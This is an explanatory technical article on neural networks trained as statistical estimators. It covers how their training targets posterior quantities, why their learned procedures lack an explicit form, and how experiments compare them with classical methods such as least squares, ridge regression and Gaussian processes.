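# Learned statistical estimators: how neural inference procedures can be interpreted and how their validity can be checked

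## How a neural network is trained to act as a statistical estimator

A learned statistical estimator is a neural network that takes a whole dataset as its input and returns an estimate of an unknown quantity, a probability distribution for that quantity, or a prediction of further data. For most textbook procedures, a statistician wrote down a model of how the data arise, derived a formula or an algorithm from it, and proved something about how the procedure behaves, usually as the sample grows large. A learned estimator is instead trained on many simulated datasets for which the correct answers are known. A training program adjusts the network until its outputs are close to those answers.

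The main reason to train a network for estimation is to save computation. Many models in geophysics, epidemiology and cognitive neuroscience make it easy to simulate data but have no usable likelihood function, meaning there is no practical way to compute how probable the observed data are under each candidate value of the unknowns. Data may also arrive faster than a slow method can process them. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of a NASA satellite, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, which measures about a million light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide. A conventional Bayesian method has to start again for every spectrum, whereas a network is trained once and then needs only a single pass per dataset. This is called amortized inference. In the point estimation applications the paper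 surveys, training took between a few minutes and a few hours, and the networks were typically a hundred times faster than classical estimators. The drawback is that nobody has written down the resulting procedure, which exists only as the numbers inside the network.

### The statistical terms

A workshop cuts metal rods. Each rod's length differs from the nominal length by θ micrometres, and a gauge measures θ with some error, giving a reading x. Here θ is a parameter, a fixed number that describes the process behind the data and that nobody observes directly. An estimator is any function that turns data into a guess at the parameter, so "report x" is one estimator and "report half of x" is another. A loss measures how bad a guess is, given the true parameter. Under squared error, guessing 2 when θ is 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Risk is the loss averaged over the datasets that could have occurred.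 If the gauge's error has mean 0 and variance 1, reporting x has a risk of 1 for every rod, because the error of the guess is the error of the gauge.

Now suppose that, over many rods, the deviations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). This is the prior, the distribution of the parameter before any data are seen. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior, the distribution of the parameter given the data. After a reading of 2, the posterior is N(1, 1/2), so the rod is probably too long, but by less than the reading. The posterior predictive distribution describes the next observation instead of the parameter. A second reading of the same rod would follow N(1, 3/2), which is wider than the posterior because the second reading has its own measurement error.

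Uncertainty about θ can be expressed with a credible interval or a confidence interval. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, so it depends on the prior for rods. For the reading of 2, it runs from −0.39 to 2.39. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated datasets, whatever that value is. For the gauge, taking the reading plus or minus 1.96 is such a procedure, and it gives 0.04 to 3.96. This procedure does not use the prior, and its 95% coverage refers to repeated measurements of the same rod.

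### The parts of the network

A neural network is a long chain of simple functions. Training determines the adjustable numbers in these functions, called weights, which then stay fixed. As the network turns an input into an output, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one dataset to the next.

Many learned estimators are transformers, the architecture that also underlies large language models. When a transformer processes a dataset, it represents each row as a vector of activations. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted average of information from the other rows. The network computes the weights in this average from the vectors, so how much each row influences another depends on the data. Stacking layers allows the network to compare observations and then do further computation on the results.

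### Training on simulated problems

Whoever trains the network first chooses a task distribution, the distribution from which the training problems come. One round of training then has these steps:

1. Draw a parameter θ from the task distribution.
2. Simulate a dataset x from the statistical model with that θ.
3. Run the network on x to obtain an output.
4. Score the output against θ with the training loss.
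5. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and begin again with a new draw.

The network never receives θ as an input; only the scoring step uses it. The procedure also doesn't need a classical estimator to imitate. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) stress that their networks train on the parameters that generated the data, not on a classical method's estimates, and that training doesn't require evaluating a likelihood.

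What such training aims at is a question of arithmetic. Write F(x) for the network's output. Over many rounds, training drives down the average of the loss between F(x) and θ, where the average runs over both the draws of θ and the datasets simulated from them. Statisticians call this average the Bayes risk. Some ideal function minimizes it, and that function is the target rule. To find the target rule, hold a dataset x fixed and ask which output would be best for it. Among all simulated problems that produced this x, the parameters follow the posterior under the task distribution. With squared error, the expected loss of answering a is

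E[(a − θ)² | x] = (a − E[θ | x])² + Var(θ | x).

The variance term does not depend on a, and the other term vanishes when a equals E[θ | x], the posterior mean. This holds for every x, so the function that returns the posterior mean for each dataset has the lowest average loss over all datasets. The task distribution therefore acts as a prior, whether or not the person who chose it meant it to express a belief. By the same identity, the network's average loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the mean squared distance between its outputs and the posterior means.

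Log loss leads to a whole distribution. The network now outputs a probability density q over possible values of θ, and the program charges it −log q(θ), which is small when q puts high density on the value that actually generated the data. For a fixed x the expected charge is

E[−log q(θ) | x] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the posterior given x, H(p) is its entropy, which the network cannot influence, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of dissimilarity that is zero when p and q coincide and positive otherwise. The target rule is therefore the posterior itself. Replace θ in this argument by an outcome y that the program has simulated but withheld from the network, and the same two lines make the posterior predictive distribution the target.

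The loss thus determines which feature of the posterior the network approximates. A network trained with a quantile loss, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates at different rates, approximates a posterior quantile, and two quantiles make a credible interval. Zammit-Mangion and his co-authors report that networks estimated posterior medians and 95% credible intervals for over 2,000 regions of the sea surface, from a million temperature observations, in three minutes on one graphics processor. If the unknown is a label, such as which of several models generated the data, a network trained with log loss (usually called cross-entropy) approximates the posterior probability of each label.

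A trained network only approximates its target rule. It may have been trained on too few simulations, or it may be too inflexible, and Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call the resulting error the amortization gap. The form of the output can also limit the approximation. If the network can only output a single bell curve and the posterior has two peaks, training with log loss pushes it towards a wide curve that covers both.

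### A network with one weight

In the workshop example, the task distribution is θ ~ N(0, 1) and the dataset is a single reading X ~ N(θ, 1). Multiplying the prior density by the density of the reading and completing the square gives a posterior proportional to exp(−(θ − x/2)²), which is N(x/2, 1/2). The target rule under squared error is the posterior mean, x/2.

Suppose the network is just F(x) = wx, with one weight w that starts at 1, so its output initially equals the gauge reading. If the first round draws θ = 0.8 and simulates x = 1.4, the output is 1.4 and the loss is 0.36. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (1.4 − 0.8) × 1.4 = 1.68, and a step of 0.05 times the slope lowers w to 0.916. Another draw may raise it again, but the loss averaged over all draws is 2w² − 2w + 1, which has its minimum at w = 1/2. With small enough steps, w settles close to 1/2. Training thus recovers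 the rule even though nobody supplied the formula, Bayes' rule or the fact that the prior was normal.

A larger network would end up near the same line if trained well, at least over the range of the training readings. About 99.5% of the simulated readings lie between −4 and 4, so the training loss barely constrains the output outside that range. A network trained with log loss to return a mean and a variance would approach a mean of x/2 and a variance of 1/2.

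Averaged over rods, the rule x/2 has a loss of 1/2, compared with 1 for the plain reading. For a particular rod, however, the risk of x/2 is 1/4 + θ²/4, which exceeds 1 when θ is more than about 1.73 away from zero and is 2.5 at θ = 3. Such rods are rare under the task distribution, so training gives them little weight.

### Four kinds of learned estimator

Networks trained in this way have several names in the literature. They differ mostly in their input, their output, and the quantity against which the program scores the output.

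| Kind | Input | Output | Target rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Bayes estimator | A dataset | A point estimate of the parameter | The best estimate under the chosen loss, such as the posterior mean |
| Neural posterior estimator | A dataset | A distribution over the parameter | The posterior |
| Prior-data fitted network (PFN) | A dataset with known outcomes, plus new cases without outcomes | A distribution over each new outcome | The posterior predictive distribution |
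| Meta-statistical model | A dataset | A property of the dataset, or of the distribution behind it | The property itself if the data determine it, otherwise its posterior mean or probability |

A PFN is a transformer trained on synthetic datasets. The best-known family of PFNs is TabPFN, which is built for tabular data. Its users want predictions and may never ask about a parameter. People who use a neural posterior estimator, however, usually have a specific scientific model whose parameters have scientific meaning. The estimator's designers may represent the posterior with a normal distribution, a mixture of normal distributions, or a normalizing flow, which transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one through a series of reversible steps.

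The meta-statistical model overlaps with the neural Bayes estimator but is distinguished by its broader task distribution, which can include several families of distributions at once. A quantity such as the standard deviation is defined for normal, uniform and gamma distributions, even though their parameters are different. Squared error still makes the posterior mean the target, but the posterior now covers uncertainty about which family the data came from as well as the parameter values within that family.

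### Inference without a change of weights

The weights are fixed after training, so the network computes whatever it infers about a new dataset in its activations, during one pass. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term also used for language models that pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The dataset or examples supplied to the network are its context. In the workshop example, the weight stays at one half, and a new reading changes only the product wx. The distinction between weights and activations is less obvious in a transformer because the proportions in the attention average change with the data, but the network computes those proportions with fixed weights too.

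"Learning" therefore covers two processes on different timescales. Training fits a rule to thousands or millions of datasets, and applying that rule then yields a conclusion from a single dataset. Ortega and colleagues (2019) argue that networks trained across tasks can simulate Bayesian inference, and *meta learned models of cognition* restates their argument in simpler form for psychologists. The derivation of the target rule explains why one would expect trained networks to do this, but it does not show that a given network comes close to that rule. How close it comes depends on the network's architecture, its training and the dataset it is given.

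### Why the order of the observations should not matter

If observations are independent draws from one distribution, their order carries no information, and a sensible estimator gives the same answer for every arrangement. Statisticians call this permutation invariance. Ten distinct observations can stand in 3,628,800 orders. A network without the property would have to learn from examples that all of these are the same dataset, and might learn it imperfectly. (For time series and maps the arrangement does carry information, and different architectures suit them.)

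The simplest way to guarantee invariance is an architecture called Deep Sets. It applies one small network φ to each observation, averages the results, and passes the average to another small network ρ:

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ( (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) ).

An average doesn't depend on the order of the observations, so neither does the output. Li and Yang compare this to the classical method of moments, in which a statistician averages a few functions of the data and converts the averages into an estimate, except that here the network learns the functions. They also note that for most models no summary of fixed length retains all the information in the data about the parameter, so reducing the sample to one average may lose useful information. Their own design returns to the observations several times, each time using its current estimate and adding a correction to it, much as an iterative fitting algorithm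 does.

If a designer treats a sample of n observations as one long vector, the general mathematical bounds on network size can grow exponentially with n, which Li and Yang call the curse of sample size. Applying the same small network to every observation also avoids this in the problems they analyse, because the number of weights no longer has to grow with the length of the input.

Attention can also respect permutation invariance, provided that the network attaches no position labels to the rows and pools them symmetrically at the end. Li and Yang's construction uses only averages, which shows that efficient estimation does not require attention. Hämäläinen, Katt and Kaski (2026) argue in *Predictive Deep Sets* that transformers succeed on datasets with labelled outcomes mainly because they are so expressive, and that training them wastes simulated data because they have no built-in preference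 for relations between features and labels.

### The experiments in *Meta-Statistical Learning*

*Meta-Statistical Learning* (2025) applied this training method to textbook problems, which already have good classical procedures to compare the network with. Its tasks are either descriptive, with answers that can be computed from the data, or inferential, with answers that are properties of the unseen distribution that produced the data.

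The descriptive tasks included the median, the correlation between two columns, a win rate and a one-dimensional optimal-transport distance. The four networks had about 10,000 weights each and trained on 30,000 datasets of 5 to 300 rows. One was an LSTM, which reads the rows in sequence and is sensitive to their order, and another was a plain transformer. The other two were versions of Set Transformer 2, which routes its attention through 16 or 32 intermediate points so that computing time grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of rows. On correlation, the LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.059, the plain transformer 0.0092 and the smaller Set Transformer 0.0075. These results are consistent with the case for permutation invariance, although the LSTM differs from the other networks in more than its sensitivity to order.

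For the inferential tasks, the training datasets had at most 150 rows. The program drew a family of distributions, then its parameters, then the data, and recorded the true value of the property to be inferred. The networks estimated the standard deviation, judged whether the data came from a normal distribution, and estimated mutual information, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, including in ways that correlation misses. The table compares the better of the main learned estimators with the best classical competitor.

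| Task and rows per dataset | Measure | Learned | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, 10–50 | Mean squared error | 0.037 | 0.12 (sample standard deviation) |
| Standard deviation, 100–150 | Mean squared error | 0.011 | 0.022 (sample standard deviation) |
| Mutual information, 10–100 | Mean squared error | 0.0046 | 0.029 (KSG, a nearest-neighbour method) |
| Mutual information, 100–200 | Mean squared error | 0.0024 | 0.0078 (KSG) |
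| Normal or not, 10–300 | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.90 (D'Agostino–Pearson test) |

The figures for the standard deviation and mutual information come from new datasets drawn from the training task distribution, which gave the networks an advantage over the classical methods. The standard-deviation network, for instance, had been trained only on normal, uniform, exponential and gamma distributions with parameters from limited ranges, and the sample standard deviation uses none of that information. As in the earlier comparison of x/2 with x, the target rule should do better on average. The experiment also shows that a network of modest size can approximate the target rule closely enough to gain this advantage, and that the advantage is largest in small samples, where prior information matters most.

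Some neural competitors estimated mutual information far less accurately. MINE, which trains a new network for each dataset, had a mean squared error of 2.5 on samples of 10 to 100 rows, more than 500 times that of the plain transformer. Even 100 rows is very little data for training a network, whereas the learned estimator was trained on 50,000 simulated datasets.

The networks' lead in normality testing is narrower. The classical tests return p-values, which the experiment converted into yes-or-no verdicts using the threshold with the highest accuracy on the training data. The non-normal datasets behind the table's figure were uniform, a family absent from training. In a separate count over 1,000 datasets of 50 rows, the plain transformer classified 912 correctly, the Set Transformer 903 and the Shapiro–Wilk test 822. The paper also compares precision and recall on these datasets, but its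 counts imply 521 positive cases for the networks and 479 for the classical tests, as if the labels were reversed for one group. This makes the precision and recall figures hard to compare but does not affect the totals of correct verdicts.

The sizes of the networks give a rough idea of which problems are hard. About 50,000 weights were enough for the normality test, while estimating mutual information took about a million. A network with fewer than 10,000 weights could reproduce the sample standard deviation, but one that estimated the true standard deviation more accurately than the sample value does needed nearly a million. A network that predicted only the correction to the sample value needed about as many.

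*MIST* (2025), a follow-up that estimates mutual information, needs one pass through the network for an estimate and two for an interval. It reports running three to four orders of magnitude faster than neural estimators that must be retrained for each dataset, and about ten times faster than KSG.

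## Why the trained procedure has no explicit form

In the workshop example, everything about the procedure is known. The target rule is x/2, training brings the single weight close to one half, and the network computes its answer with one multiplication. In a realistic learned estimator, three things may be unknown: the formula of the target rule, the gap between that rule and the trained network, and the steps the network takes from the data to its answer. In *Meta-Statistical Learning*, Peyrard and Cho (2025) list the third among the limitations of their estimators, writing that the precise algorithm "becomes unknown and difficult to interpret". Someone can know one of the three without knowing the others, so the formula and the gap need separate treatment.

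### The formula, the gap and the steps

A target rule always has a definition, but it may not have an explicit formula. For the standard-deviation network, the target rule is a posterior mean over four families of distributions and their parameters. This mean has no short expression, though a statistician could evaluate it numerically because all four families have likelihoods.

TabPFN's target rule is harder to write down. In *Position*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe its task distribution as a program that draws a random causal graph, attaches an activation function and noise to each node, and takes the features and the outcome from randomly chosen nodes. A posterior would have to range over all such graphs, and they consider approximating it with traditional methods unthinkable. The target rule thus amounts to the data-generating program and the instruction to predict as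 well as possible.

Without a formula for the target rule, it is hard to measure how far the network is from it. A PFN's log loss includes the average entropy of the target distribution, which the network cannot influence. If nobody can compute the target rule, usually nobody can compute this entropy either. A loss of 0.70 could then mean an entropy of 0.69 and an almost perfect network, or an entropy of 0.40 and a poor one. Because the loss is an average, the network could also make large errors on rare datasets even if its loss were only 0.01 above the entropy.

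A trained network may not closely match its target rule even when that rule has a known formula. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on simulated coin flips, where a program drew a probability of heads and then flipped the coin. If that probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the target rule after n heads in n flips gives the next head a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 2/3 after one flip and 11/12 after ten. The network failed on these all-heads datasets. Its attention takes a weighted average over the rows, and the average of ten identical vectors is the same as one of them, so the result doesn't depend on the number of flips, and more training would not help. (The averaging in Deep Sets has the same limitation unless the designer supplies n separately.) One remedy they suggest is adding an all-zero entry to the attention average, so that its value changes with n.

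### What a formula makes visible

Least squares shows what an explicit procedure offers. Given outcomes y and a matrix X of predictors, it chooses the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors, Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Anyone can derive the procedure's behaviour from this formula. Multiplying every outcome by ten multiplies every coefficient by ten, and the order of the rows has no effect. The inverse does not exist if one predictor is an exact combination of the others or if there are more coefficients than rows, so the formula also shows when the method fails. If the average outcome is Xβ, the estimate is unbiased, and proving this does not require assuming a normal distribution.

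It is also easy to see that least squares is sensitive to outliers. With a single predictor and a line through the origin, the estimated slope is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ². The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) give a slope of 1. Changing the last outcome from 3 to 30 raises the slope to 95/14, or about 6.8, and a single point can move it arbitrarily far. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness and another that comes from using one β for everybody. If two equally large groups have opposite slopes and the same predictor values, least squares returns the average slope, which describes neither group.

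A trained network is also literally a formula, since one could print it with all its weights. Some of its properties follow from the architecture, such as permutation invariance and the failure to count coins, but most do not. Multiplying any dataset by ten multiplies its sample standard deviation by ten, but nobody can tell whether Peyrard and Cho's standard-deviation network has this property by reading its 950,000 weights. Peyrard and Cho report that their models struggled with inputs on larger scales than those in training.

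A Gaussian process is a closer relative of a PFN, since both can return a predictive distribution for a new outcome. It treats the unknown function as random and describes it with a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. One common building block for inputs a distance τ apart is

k(τ) = exp(−2π²σ²τ²) cos(2πμτ).

Suppose τ is in years, μ is 1 and σ is 0.1. The cosine then repeats every year while the exponential decays, so values one year apart have a correlation of 0.82 and values three years apart have a correlation of 0.17. An analyst can check whether a slowly changing yearly cycle is plausible, add a second kernel for a long-term trend, or use the same kernel for another dataset. The predictive mean also has a formula, k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y. Here K contains the kernel values between observed inputs, k* contains the kernel values between the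 observed inputs and the new one, and s² is the noise variance.

Müller and colleagues describe prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) trained on data simulated from Gaussian processes. The training program draws the settings of a kernel, then the inputs, then outcomes from the corresponding Gaussian process. For a new dataset, the network returns predictions that approximate an average over possible kernels, but it does not return a kernel. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a PFN's weights and activations encode only implicitly the structure that is explicit in a Gaussian process. They had to train a separate decoder to recover a kernel from one such network.

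Some restricted cases have an explicit form. Yao and colleagues prove that, with squared-error loss, fixed features and a linear output layer, several kinds of adaptation inside a network are equivalent to kernel ridge regression, which has the same predictive mean as a Gaussian process. In a deep transformer, each row's features depend on the other rows, so the theorem doesn't directly supply a kernel for a trained PFN.

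### Where the information about a dataset sits

How much we can tell about how a learned estimator works depends partly on what its designer fixed in advance. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) write amortized predictors as f(x, g(D)), where g turns the dataset D into a representation and f uses it to answer a query x. They divide these predictors into three classes, according to whether the network has to learn f, g or both.

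| Class | Dataset function g | Prediction function f | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | Learned | Fixed, such as a known simulator | Neural Bayes estimators and neural posterior estimators |
| Implicit | Fixed; passes on the dataset or part of it | Learned | PFNs such as TabPFN |
| Explicit | Learned; produces a compact summary | Learned | Neural processes that first compress the dataset |

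Their example is the motion of an object on different planets. A parametric method takes Newton's laws as given and estimates each planet's gravitational constant. An implicit method predicts further positions from observed ones without reporting a constant. An explicit method learns the shared laws and a short description of each planet. Meta-statistical models fit these three categories less neatly. Like parametric methods, they return a named quantity, but it need not be the parameter of any one fixed model or lead to a prediction.

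The label "explicit" means that the dataset is summarized explicitly, not that the steps are readable. A neural posterior estimator outputs a distribution over parameters that a scientist understands, but it computes that distribution with learned weights. The implicit class lacks even the explicit summary, and Mittal and colleagues note that it is hard to pinpoint which activations describe the dataset and which belong to the prediction. The division is partly a convention, since any calculation in g could be moved into f. However, f cannot be moved entirely into g, because g never receives the query.

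### Why the loss leaves the computation open

The training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so two networks that return the same output for every dataset have the same loss, even if their internal computations differ. Minimizing the loss therefore does not favor either network.

A loss that trains a network to output the variance of a sample cannot determine which method the network will use to compute it. One method finds the mean, subtracts it from each observation and averages the squares. Another takes half the squared difference between every ordered pair of observations, including each observation paired with itself, and averages those. For the observations 1 and 5, the first method computes a mean of 3 and averages 4 and 4, while the second averages 0, 8, 8 and 0. Both give 4, and algebra shows that they agree on every dataset, but only the first computes a mean.

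The loss also does not fully determine the network's outputs. Two networks with equal losses may be wrong on different datasets, and their outputs may differ by any amount on data unlike the training data. The architecture, initial weights and optimization details influence which of the many possible solutions a network reaches.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a transformer's attention mechanism can influence which algorithm it learns. The study trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a clock face with 59 hours. The networks usually arranged the numbers around circles. A standard transformer used the Clock algorithm, which adds the two numbers' angles using the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and selects the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplication, which a transformer with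 constant attention had no easy way to do. That transformer used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which slice of the circle it lies in, using absolute values instead of multiplication.

If neighbouring numbers are an angle w apart, the two algorithms score a candidate answer c as follows:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

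Both scores are highest at the correct sum, but the extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Combining several circles with different spacings compensated for this in the Pizza network. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the experimenters isolated single circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in this network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

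The study is good evidence that the data and the task do not determine which algorithm a network learns. It is weaker evidence that behaviour cannot reveal the algorithm, because the networks agree only in their chosen answers and could be told apart from their scores alone. A PFN returns a whole distribution, so its outputs may reveal more about how it works than a single label would.

Whether the two algorithms differ also depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, a number between 0 and 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 can only be 10. The networks do something similar with approximate groups. Neurons of one frequency narrow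 the answer to a set of candidates, and combining a few frequencies leaves one clear answer. The number of frequencies needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. A claim that two learned estimators "use the same method" also needs to specify the level of description, since both might average similar cases but compute similarity in different ways.

### What finite experiments can establish about a mechanism

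*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as statistical. It defines a mechanism θ as the causal law that gives the probability of a system's next internal state from its present one. A design is a finite set of actions, each of which sets some variables, lets the system run and records others. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, where F is some property of the mechanism. A certificate is a rule for deciding after each trial whether to assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

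The central quantity is the information distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false:

D*(θ) = max over w of inf over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here wₐ is the share of trials that use action a, Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of the results recorded for that action, and θ′ ranges over the falsifying mechanisms and their limits. A large D* means even the most similar falsifying mechanism would soon produce visibly different results.

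The main theorem is that an experiment can certify a claim exactly when D* is greater than zero. If D* is zero, some mechanisms that make the claim false produce results arbitrarily close to the real ones. Any rule that often asserted the claim under the real mechanism would then also assert it too often under a false one, even with more data of the same kind. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, and a suitable adaptive experiment approaches this minimum as α goes to zero. With α at 0.05 and D* at 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials.

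The clearest example is a pair of networks with four noisy units each. One has feedback connections and the other is a one-way chain, but they have identical input–output probabilities for the chosen input, output and delay, so D* is zero for any experiment restricted to that behaviour. Integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts depend on one another, is 0.28 bits for the first network and zero for the second. Recording one internal unit is enough to tell the networks apart at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Unlike the clock and pizza networks, this pair agrees in the full distribution of the output.

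Ordinary training also produces such variety. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones so far. All reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units encoded the answer, they replaced the activations of a set of units with those from another input and checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

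None of these systems is a statistical estimator, so the experiments don't measure how much learned estimators vary. The theorem still limits what matching outputs can prove. If a network reproduces the sample variance on every test, that supports a claim about which function it computes, but not a claim that it computes the mean as an intermediate step. Access to the weights reveals every elementary multiplication, but a claim about what those multiplications do across all inputs still rests on a finite sample.

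Some claims about mechanisms take far more interventions to establish than others. In a test of recalling capital cities with the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a language model, it took 100 interventions to certify that three attention components could together carry the answer, and about 114,000 to certify that no pair could. By analogy, showing that some part of an estimator carries a sample mean should be much easier than showing that no smaller part could.

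### Classical methods without a closed form

One objection is that many classical statistical procedures also lack closed forms. Maximum likelihood often needs numerical optimization, a random forest may contain thousands of branching rules that nobody reads, and a Monte Carlo sampler returns random draws. If these are acceptable, a neural network can't be distinguished from them by its lack of a simple formula.

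Logistic regression is a fair test, because its coefficients have no general closed form. The computer searches for the values that make the observed labels most probable. But the objective is known for the dataset at hand, and at its maximum the estimates satisfy

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 0,

where pᵢ is the fitted probability for case i. If the model has an intercept and 30 of 100 patients relapsed, the fitted probabilities must add up to 30. Anyone can check this after the search, without knowing which path it took. The equations also expose a breaking point, since no finite solution exists if the predictors separate the two outcomes perfectly.

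A random forest is defined by a stated algorithm rather than a simple final formula. The algorithm resamples the training data, grows a tree on each resample by choosing splits according to a fixed criterion, and averages the trees' predictions. Each prediction from a standard regression forest is therefore a weighted average of the training outcomes, so it can never exceed the largest of them.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, the main family of samplers for Bayesian inference, generates a random sequence of parameter values whose long-run frequencies match the posterior. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it is correct in the limit of infinite computation. It has to be restarted for every dataset, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that this takes more computation when the prior comes from a simulator or a causal model. But the user can normally make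 the result more accurate by running the sampler longer, whereas repeating a fixed network's pass over the same input returns the same answer.

The limit theorem does not guarantee that any particular finite run is accurate. A sampler can get stuck near one peak of a posterior with two, and the user may not notice. Learned estimators also have a stated objective and training algorithm, but these apply to the average over simulated problems. For the dataset at hand, the only stated algorithm is to multiply and add with the stored weights, which describes every other neural network equally well. There is also no general counterpart to the logistic equations for checking the answer. A user who has the likelihood can still compare the output with a slower method, but many learned estimators were developed for problems that have no usable likelihood.

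### The case for prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues, who include developers of TabPFN, think the benefits of PFNs outweigh this drawback. They predict that PFNs will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction, partly because of speed-ups of more than 200 times on small datasets and 10,000 times for extrapolating learning curves. They also report that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the second version of TabPFN did better in five seconds than any competing method did after four hours of tuning. These figures support the claim about speed and, for tables of that size, accuracy, but they don't establish that PFNs will become dominant.

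They also argue that PFNs change what a statistician has to specify. A random forest is imperative because its inventor wrote down the steps, whereas a PFN is declarative because its designer describes the kind of data to expect and training finds a way to predict it. To allow for gamma-distributed noise or missing values, the designer adds examples of them to the simulated datasets. Training needs no likelihood, so the prior can be anything the designer can simulate.

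Müller and colleagues acknowledge that PFNs can be less interpretable than traditional methods because they hide the latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generated the data. It is also less clear which datasets PFNs suit. They may approximate Bayesian prediction badly even on data that the prior allows for, and the paper does not establish when or why this happens. Müller and colleagues argue, however, that an openly stated prior provides "a different but valuable form of interpretability".

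This answer is right about the target rule, because users can learn which assumptions a PFN was meant to use by reading the simulation program, often more easily than by reading the code of an elaborate prediction method. But the trained network still got the coin-flipping answer wrong, even though the simulation program is only a few lines long and the target rule fits on one line. The paper also proposes that future PFNs report a posterior over the latent variables alongside their predictions. Users could compare that posterior with their knowledge of the subject, although it would itself be the output of a learned procedure.

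## Identifying the procedure from its outputs

To study a learned estimator without access to its weights, researchers usually design some datasets, run the network and several known estimators on them, and see which estimator's outputs the network's outputs match most closely. The results support a claim about the function the network computes, at least on datasets like those tested. How much the experiment reveals depends mostly on the choice of datasets.

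### A worked example

Take regression through the origin with the points (1, 2) and (2, 2). The sum of the squared inputs, Σxᵢ², is 5, and the sum of the products, Σxᵢyᵢ, is 6. Three candidate estimators turn these sums into a slope:

- Least squares returns 6/5 = 1.2.
- Ridge regression adds λw² to the sum of squared errors, which pulls the slope w towards zero. It returns 6/(5 + λ), or 1.0 with a penalty λ of 1.
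- Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that lowers the error. If the error is half the sum of squares, its derivative at zero is −6, so one step of size 0.1 gives 0.6.

The prediction at x = 1 equals the slope, so a single query shows which slope a network has used. An answer of 1.0 could come from ridge regression or from one gradient step of size 1/6. Changing the outcomes wouldn't distinguish them, because at these inputs both estimators multiply Σxᵢyᵢ by 1/6.

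Changing the scale of the inputs does help distinguish the procedures. For the points (2, 2) and (4, 2), the squared inputs sum to 20 and the input-output products sum to 12. Ridge regression returns 12/21, or 0.57, the gradient step returns 2.0, and least squares returns 0.6. The ridge and least squares results are close, but shrinking the inputs to 0.1 and 0.2 separates them, because least squares then returns 12 while ridge still returns 0.57.

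In practice the experimenter doesn't know the penalty or the step size, and has to fit each one and check whether a single setting works for every dataset. If a network returned 1.0 on the first dataset and 0.57 on the second, a penalty of 1 would reproduce both outputs, whereas a single gradient step would reproduce them only with a step size of 1/6 for the first and 1/21 for the second.

The datasets that best separate the candidate procedures are often unusual, and a network may follow none of the candidates on data unlike its training data. This problem recurs in the real studies.

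### Linear regression in context

Akyürek et al. (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, ran this kind of experiment on transformers trained to do linear regression. For each training dataset, they drew a coefficient vector w and 40 inputs x from a normal distribution and computed the outcomes wᵀx. The network predicted each outcome from the preceding input-outcome pairs.

Setting a transformer's weights by hand can show which algorithms it is able to implement. With d predictors, a constant number of layers can perform one gradient step on one example, using activation vectors whose length grows in proportion to d. A constant number of layers can also add one observation to a ridge regression solution, using a formula for updating a matrix inverse, but this requires vectors whose length grows with d². Stacking more of these layers allows more steps. These constructions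 prove that suitable weights exist, but they don't show whether training finds them.

One study compared trained networks with candidate procedures by measuring the average squared difference between their predictions. It also recovered the coefficients each network had in effect used, by regressing the network's predictions on many query inputs. With eight predictors and no noise, the squared difference between a 16-layer network and least squares was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averages and single gradient steps matched the network much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the network's predictions agreed with those of the smallest such vector, which least squares conventionally selects.

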